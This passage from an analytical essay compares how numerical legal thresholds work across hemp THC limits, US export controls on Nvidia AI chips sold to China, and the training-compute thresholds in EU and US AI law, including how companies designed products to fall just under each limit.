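where 0.877 allows for the carbon dioxide that THCA loses on heating. Suppose a flower contains 0.2% delta-9 and 20% THCA (invented figures). It is under 0.3% on the first measure, but its total THC is about 17.7%, as strong as ordinary marijuana. In 2024 the Drug Enforcement Administration took the position that such flower was not hemp, because the 2018 act told officials to test crops by a method that counts THCA. Shops went on selling it.

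The first federal appeals court to consider delta-8 did so in a case about counterfeits. AK Futures, which made delta-8 vaping products under the brand name Cake, sued a distributor, Boyd Street Distro, for selling copies. Boyd argued that AK Futures could not hold a trademark for an illegal product. According to Justia's *AK Futures LLC v. Boyd Street Distro, LLC* (2022), the trial court held that the 2018 act had legalised the products, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its injunction against Boyd.

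The appeals court read the definition literally. The definition covered hemp's derivatives and cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC and CBD) and limited only delta-9 THC. The judges would not add an unwritten prohibition, as with the bear at Schauer's restaurant. Judge Fisher wrote that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, "then it is for Congress to fix its mistake" (quoted in the ABA Journal).

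Miller Nash's *The Ninth Circuit Leaves Open the Delta-8 THC Legal Loophole* warns against treating the decision as an unlimited licence to make or sell delta-8, since the court was ruling on a preliminary injunction in a trademark dispute. States could still ban the products, and federal food law still applied. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to sellers of cannabis edibles, some of whom had copied the packaging of familiar snacks, but many products stayed on the shelves. In von Wright's terms, Congress had gone beyond weak permission by expressly exempting hemp from the drug ban, but the exemption applied only to that ban.

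### From a percentage to a fixed amount

Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the amendment applies the 0.3% limit to total THC, including THCA. The statutory text in Mondaq's *Congress Moves to Redefine Hemp* adds a separate limit of 0.4 mg per container for finished products, which counts every form of THC and any other cannabinoid with similar effects. The amendment also excludes cannabinoids that manufacturers synthesise outside the plant, including delta-8 made from CBD.

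The new product limit cuts the allowance for a single 4 g sweet to a thirtieth of what it was, and for a 50 g bar to less than a three-hundredth. Adding sugar to make a product heavier no longer raises its allowance. A maker could still split its sweets among more containers, but a customer would have to open 13 of them to get 5 mg. Congress told the FDA to clarify what counts as a container, which didn't matter when the limit was a percentage.

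The lower limit also catches harmless products. Some CBD oils contain traces of THC from the plant, which may exceed 0.4 mg a bottle, according to Legal Reader's *Federal Hemp Rules Restricting THC Face Pushback*. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry body, estimates that the amendment could eliminate about 95% of the market in hemp-derived cannabinoids. The industry has an interest in a high figure, but if the estimate is even roughly right, nearly the whole market depended on the old limit being looser.

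The amendment was due to take effect on 12 November 2026, but only part of it did. President Trump signed a delay on 2 September that moved most of the changes to 11 December (Hasse, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, 2026). Since 12 November, products no longer count as hemp if they contain cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce naturally. The FDA was supposed to publish a list of natural cannabinoids by 10 February but had not done so when the ban began (National Law Review, *Some Hemp Is Now Illegal*, 2026). Delta-8 occurs naturally in small amounts, so sellers assume it stays legal until December however they make it.

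In early December, the 0.4 mg limit was law but not yet in force, and Congress was still considering alternatives. Representative James Comer and Senator Rand Paul, both of Kentucky, asked Trump on 4 December to support another year's delay, according to WEKU's *With hemp ban days away, Comer and Paul appeal to Trump* (2026). Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar had a bill to replace the new limits.

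### Two limits on one chip

US controls on AI chips are meant to keep China from acquiring enough computing power for advanced military and AI work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, looks at a chip's specifications because it can't observe what a buyer will do with the chip.

In October 2022 the bureau began to require a licence, which it would usually refuse, for any chip that reached two limits at once. One was a processing performance of 4,800. The bureau calculated this by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which put it over this limit at 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, but 624 × 8 gives the same result, so a maker gains nothing by quoting the faster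 speed.

The other limit was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) of interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection should make a chip less useful for that work but still suitable for smaller jobs.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to get under just one. Within weeks it offered the A800, which had the A100's full processing power and a 400 GB/s interconnect. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". The H800 followed in 2023, matching the newer H100's processing power for AI work, with the same 400 GB/s interconnect as the A800. It scored about 15,800 on processing performance, more than three times the limit, and still needed no licence.

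### The second rule and the H20

The bureau dropped the interconnect limit in October 2023. It kept the processing measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon die in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could combine four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each to get as much processing as one H100.

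Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters had to report a second tier of somewhat weaker chips to the bureau before shipping them. This tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

These figures left little room for a powerful chip. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a density below 1.6 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, well beyond the largest single die that manufacturers can print. To avoid both tiers, a single-die chip therefore had to have a TPP under 2,400 and a density under 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 1.3% below the limit. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9.

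The table sets the main chips against both rules, using Nvidia's published specifications. TPP and density figures are rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Under the limit | Licence needed |
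| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Under the limit | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Under the limit | Under the limit |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

With the interconnect limit gone, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s. It also gave the chip more memory bandwidth, which neither rule limited, so the H20 can read data from its own memory faster than the H100 can.

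Memory bandwidth matters most when people use a finished model. To write each word, or part of a word, the chip must read the model's stored parameters. If those take up 40 GB, an H100 can read them at most about 84 times a second and an H20 100 times, so the H20 could be faster for a single user. An operator who serves many users at once can share each reading among them, which makes the H100's much greater processing power matter more. Training also depends heavily on processing power, and the H20 has only about 15% as much as the H100.

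Nvidia did the same with a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Its TPP of about 5,300 was over the 4,800 limit for consumer products, and the company soon offered Chinese customers a 4090 D with a TPP of about 4,700.

### What DeepSeek's H800s show

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800 chips. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek estimated would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. In the company's own tests, the model performed comparably to leading American models of the time.

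DeepSeek trained a strong model on chips that Nvidia had designed to pass under the 2022 interconnect limit, which is good evidence against that limit. Doing so took engineering work, such as setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication. Some of that work dealt with the slower links between servers, which would have been a problem with H100s too, so the reduced interconnect can't account for all of it.

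The result is much weaker evidence about export controls in general. The H800 had the full processing power of an H100 for this kind of work, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the October 2023 rule. On 2,048 H800s, the V3 run would have lasted about 57 days. On the same number of H20s, with the same share of their processing power in use, it would have taken more than a year. The second rule limited training more tightly than the first, even though Nvidia again designed a chip to fit it.

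The $5.6 million also doesn't cover DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, or show how many chips it owned. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, US officials have claimed that DeepSeek trained models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and a recent study found numerical patterns in Chinese models that point to Blackwell hardware. If Chinese developers took the risk of using banned chips, the legal ones probably didn't meet their needs.

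### From a published line to case-by-case licences

The H20 was exempt from licensing for about 18 months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The new requirement targeted the qualities on which Nvidia had been competing. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell.

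In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

Trump went further that December and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026, the bureau issued a rule replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 fits easily within these limits, while AMD's competing MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. The bureau seems to have set the limits to accommodate these two existing products, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with a limit already in place.

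A chip below these figures still needs a licence, so meeting the new limit only allows an exporter to apply for one. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions. Independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of the bureau, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. American reluctance was one obstacle, and another was Beijing's restriction of imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under China's own import licences in August. James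 (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

The American approvals were far larger than the early shipments. Records released by a House committee show licences for nearly 880,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent asked for 150,000 and got permission for all of them. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and got permission for 75,000, which suggests that the review did limit quantities.

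Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. At about the same time, Financial Express cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, and an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales or the estimate is too high.

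Congress may soon tighten the rules again. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. One of the bills would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

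### Renting what a company may not buy

All these limits applied to the export of chips, but a company can use a chip without importing it. Chinese firms rented Nvidia processors in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

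On 19 November 2026 the bureau extended its controls to renting. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs American permission to give a company based in China access to covered chips with a combined TPP above 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several centres, but the bureau adds together centres that share computing work. Separate groups of 700 could still serve users of a finished model, but they would be a poor substitute for a large cluster in a single training run.

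The bureau also maintains that much of this renting was never legal. Its October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau now reads those words as having always covered rentals. The Ninth Circuit took the opposite approach to hemp, applying the statute as written and leaving Congress to close the gap. Data-centre owners who relied on the 2023 wording can similarly argue that the rule should be applied as written, though no court has yet ruled on this.

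### Failures, or what the limits were for?

Hemp farmers needed a THC limit that their plants could meet and a laboratory could check. A farmer can buy seed bred for low THC, but she can't know what others will do with the harvest, so a ban on growing cannabis "for intoxication" would have left her unsure whether her crop was legal. Comer, who supports the industry, told the Kentucky Hemp Association in November 2026 that hemp had done "exactly what I hoped it would do" as an alternative to tobacco.

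Senator Mitch McConnell, another Kentucky Republican, championed the legalisation of hemp in 2018. He wrote the 2025 amendment into a spending bill because of the intoxicating products that followed, and he, at least, saw the sweets as a failure of the rule. The FDA Law Blog's *Changes to “Hemp” Definition Set to Close the Farm Bill Loophole* (2026) notes that he wanted to preserve industrial hemp and non-intoxicating CBD.

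The proposals now before Congress suggest that the original limit was applied to both hemp plants and the products made from them, but suited only the plants. RTTNews' *Senators Update Hemp Bill With New THC Limits* (2026) reports that the Sheehy–Klobuchar bill would raise the limit for hemp to 1% by dry weight, ban delta-8, and set separate limits for drinks and other consumables. The senators want to save the trade and McConnell wants to end most of it, but neither side would keep a plant's THC percentage as the only limit on a sweet. Minnesota similarly set a separate limit for edibles in 2022, when it allowed those made from hemp but capped them at 5 mg of THC a serving.

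With chips, the government wanted to restrict the most capable products and leave ordinary trade open, a policy that encourages companies to design weaker chips for that trade. Early in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut-off to let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Within about ten days, she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except for the most powerful ones. An engineer could have taken the first remark as a threat to control chips like the H20 and the second as a request to design them.

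The A800 and H800 are easier to judge than the H20. The interconnect limit was supposed to make chips much less useful for large-scale training, but Nvidia met it without giving up any processing power. The bureau abandoned the limit after a year. The H20 gave up about 85% of the H100's processing power, so it stayed within the bureau's chosen limit on training. If the aim was also to limit how well Chinese companies could run finished models, the bureau had left out the most important measure, memory bandwidth, as it acknowledged when it began restricting it in 2025.

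People who favour sales also argue that a tighter limit could defeat its purpose, because keeping Nvidia out of China would give Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected home market in which to improve its chips. The Business Times considers this the best argument against the restrictions. The argument supports a higher limit, but it doesn't justify a limit that measures the wrong thing.

The two limits also changed the law in opposite directions. Before October 2022 Nvidia could generally sell its best chips to Chinese companies, so the cap left them with weaker ones, the A800 and the H20, just as a cyclist after 1997 raced with a haematocrit of 49% instead of 55%. Before 2018 federal law banned THC sweets altogether, and the 0.3% limit set by Congress let a new industry sell intoxicating sweets at petrol stations.

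## What may AI developers do below a compute threshold?

Export controls limit the chips a company may buy. Laws in Europe and the United States also impose duties on companies that use more than a set amount of computation to train an AI model. This computation, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's is ten times higher.

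Lawmakers worry about models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example by automating cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a company has to reserve its chips in advance and can estimate how much compute it will use.

### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, training compute is roughly

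C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold.

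Other models use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek's V3, the model trained on H800 chips, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. With 37 billion as P and 14.8 trillion tokens, its training compute comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers may also work from chip time:

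C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours give the same answer if the H800s averaged about a third of their peak 16-bit speed.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. Both models came out before the EU's duties took effect, but only Llama, the weaker model in those tests, exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

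The estimates are also approximate. The Commission accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

### A presumption in one direction

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

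The provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the market, must then notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. It may still train and release the model, although the Commission can later order it to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

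A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the best models. The provider must produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have made the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

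No matching presumption favours models below 10²⁵ FLOP, just as none favoured American fishing crews under the 5% limit. Classification depends on capabilities, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that equals the best in the world is already in the systemic-risk class. But its provider has no duty to notify anyone, because the Commission recognises only the compute threshold and a related rule for modified models as triggers for notification. The provider would have to decide for itself whether the model belongs in the class, without a number or an official test to go by.

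The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It looks at criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Another criterion, the model's impact on the EU market, has its own threshold. The law presumes that the impact is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider has to wait at least six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reconsider it.

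The compute threshold is therefore neither a safe harbour nor a complete test of which models are covered, though in practice it probably determines coverage in most cases. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note on its priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but put off work on the systemic-risk criteria. The Commission is not known to have designated any model. Published lists of models "presumed" to pose systemic risk are based on outside estimates of compute, not official decisions.

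The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Late that month it asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, and in October it was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not imply that any company broke the law.

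### Smaller models and modified ones

Providers of general-purpose models trained with well below 10²⁵ FLOP still have duties under the EU AI Act. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act defines "general-purpose" without a numerical threshold, so the European Commission added one in its guidelines. The Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

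The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. But its own examples show that compute and parameter count are only loosely related. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

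The figure is only an indicator, and the definition in words takes precedence. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be.

Companies often modify a model that somebody else trained. Under the guidelines, a company that does this probably takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission made this threshold relative because teaching a larger model the same new material takes more compute.

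For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay under the indicator, although training a new model with the same amount would put that model over the Article 51 threshold. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the indicator for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is almost four times stricter. The one-third figure is again only an indicator of a significant change in the model, and the Commission expected few modifications to reach it at first.

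### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first major American compute threshold, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training runs, their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

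California then adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53. The law requires developers above it to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and forbids them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

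New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same compute threshold and revenue test. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was worded generally but would have applied only above a numerical threshold. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

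| Rule | Threshold | Further test | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Reports on training, security and red-teaming |
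| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety plan for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | A published safety plan and incident reports |

All these numbers trigger extra requirements, and none limits how much compute a developer may use. A company that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in California breaks no rule by doing so, but it has more paperwork and can be fined for not completing it.

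A revenue test spares small companies from the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A laboratory with billions in investment and no product yet could train a very large model and still be exempt from those duties. The two-part chip rule of October 2022 had a similar weakness.

### Practices banned at any size

Article 5 of the AI Act instead bans nine practices, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, more than for breaches of the general-purpose rules, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

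The article defines these practices almost entirely in words. A company that sells employers a system for reading their staff's emotions cannot defend itself by showing that it trained the system with little compute. The exceptions for medical and safety uses depend on the system's purpose rather than the compute used to train it.

One number does help decide what is forbidden. Police generally may not use live facial recognition or similar biometric systems in public places. One exception lets them look for a suspect, but only if the offence is on a list in the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law. (A 24-hour deadline elsewhere in the article covers late requests for permission in emergencies.)

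The four-year threshold limits which offences qualify for the exception. It doesn't measure the surveillance, so the police can't bring a case within the exception by changing how they use their cameras. A national parliament could do so for a listed offence by raising the maximum sentence from three years to four, but the police would still need approval from a court or independent authority.

The newest prohibition applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI-made sexual imagery of children and of identifiable people who have not consented. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites the spread of "nudification" apps as a reason for an explicit ban. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, companies may not sell a system made to produce such imagery, or one without reasonable safety measures to prevent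 it, and nobody may use a system to produce it.

Lawmakers could have defined reasonable measures by a number, for example by requiring an image generator to refuse 99% of forbidden requests in a test. The provider would then have known how good its filter had to be and how many failures it was allowed. The word "reasonable" leaves the provider less certain of its legal position, but gives it no published failure rate to design to.

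### What the count leaves out

Laws that use training compute as a proxy must specify which computation counts, and each definition leaves out something that can make a model more capable.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model or improves its behaviour. The EU counts it if the developer does it before deployment, but the 2023 American order left unclear whether it counted, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the main training run. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and that developers did it too often for anyone to keep measuring it.

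They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, counting the extra 1% would barely change the total, even though the model had improved as much as it would have with several times the compute. Their percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into the later stages of training.

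Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the compute it spends generating private training data, including data it discards. It need not count the compute used to train the other model or to generate publicly available synthetic data. The Commission excludes the latter because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data. A developer can therefore benefit from a very large training run without adding that run's compute to its own total.

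A user can also get better answers by letting a finished model work for longer, which doesn't count as training compute. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as much to reason through 100,000 tokens before it answers.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules all ignore the compute used to run a model. He suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more compute for each answer. These figures are illustrative, and the actual trade-off must vary greatly from task to task. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU must keep assessing the risks while the models are in use, but using more compute to run a smaller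 model does not by itself bring it over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

### Why cutting compute is not like replacing the windows

A developer who trains a model with less compute to avoid a threshold will generally get a less capable and less dangerous model. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to think compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. A factory owner, by contrast, could replace broken windows without making the machinery any safer.

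They also argue for using compute only as a first filter. A company that crosses the line should have to tell the regulator and test its model, and the results should largely determine which safeguards the model needs. If the threshold covers a harmless large model by mistake, fairly little damage is done, because the developer has to do some testing and paperwork but can keep the model on the market.

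The argument holds if the developer changes only the amount of compute, and Heim and Koessler say that it assumes a given architecture and training method. Companies differ in both. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B with a small fraction of the compute, so a regulator comparing their totals would have ranked the weaker model higher. Distillation and longer reasoning further weaken the link between training compute and capability.

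Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that the correlation between compute in the main training run and capability had weakened, partly for these reasons. They still considered compute the best available measure before a model is deployed. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the second can fairly be read as a qualification by someone sympathetic to the idea.

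Treating the threshold as a filter also does little about the models it misses. A harmless model above the threshold gets an evaluation that can show it is harmless, but a dangerous model below it may not be evaluated unless its developer chooses to do so or the Commission notices it.

Regulators also do not routinely check developers' compute totals. Heim and Koessler consider it an advantage that outsiders, such as companies that rent out chips, could verify a developer's figure. But existing laws rely on developers' own reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

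### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen roughly threefold each year. The range for the halving time was wide, from about five to fourteen months.

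Suppose a capability takes C₀ to reach today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

C₀ / gᵗ.

The table starts with a capability that needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the EU threshold, and compares a threefold yearly gain with a sixfold one.

| | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Needed now | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Needed after one year | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
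| Needed after two years | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

At the threefold rate, a developer can reach the capability after two years without exceeding 10²⁵. At the sixfold rate, the compute required falls below that threshold in about 15 months and to a quarter of it after two years.

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁵ FLOP will achieve after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If it grows sixfold each year, the equivalent is 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model under the EU threshold could match one that would originally have exceeded California's as well.

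As efficiency improves, developers can train a more capable model below the threshold without evading anything. Heim and Koessler distinguish these gradual improvements from deliberate circumvention, which is reasonable for assigning blame, but the legal result is the same because the model is below the threshold either way. The calculation assumes that efficiency improves equally for every ability, and nobody knows whether an average for language models holds for something as specific as finding software vulnerabilities.

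### Should the threshold go up or down?

If the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to catch models above some fixed level of danger, this drift is a reason to lower it. But most political pressure has been to raise it, because developers also keep using more compute and a growing number of models exceed it.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the range is 45 to 148. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The EU will not regulate all of these models, because some will never be on sale there and others may not count as general-purpose.

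Current counts are uncertain. Kumar and Manning, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, put the number of publicly available models over 10²⁵ at about 30 in April 2025. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Epoch's count for April 2026 was 12. Its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) then put the figure for May at over 30 and described this as more than a doubling. A running total cannot have fallen from 30 to 12, so these figures probably rest on different ways of counting, or one of the reports is wrong. They do not establish that the number doubled in a month.

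France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it still had not committed to doing so by April 2026. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments. As of early December, the Commission is not known to have proposed a new figure.

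Article 51 leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. It requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms mean that 10²⁵ FLOP produces a more capable model than before, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. But the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, and as those improve, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP is less likely to match them, so on that definition the threshold should rise.

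Erben and colleagues favour using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a law could do this by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet that threshold from 2025 to 2028. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and it would rise whenever someone completed a larger run.

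That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it would also release models from scrutiny because others had overtaken them. A model that could help someone attack a power grid does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. Heim and Koessler point out that society may adapt, for instance by strengthening its defences, and that experience may show some models to be less dangerous than regulators feared. Either would be a good reason to raise the line. The number of models above it indicates how much work the regulator has, not how dangerous each model is.

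### Has any developer stayed under a threshold to avoid the duties?

There is no well-documented case of a developer limiting a training run to avoid these duties. Kumar and Manning suggest that their forecast might be too high because the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, but they do not report observing this.

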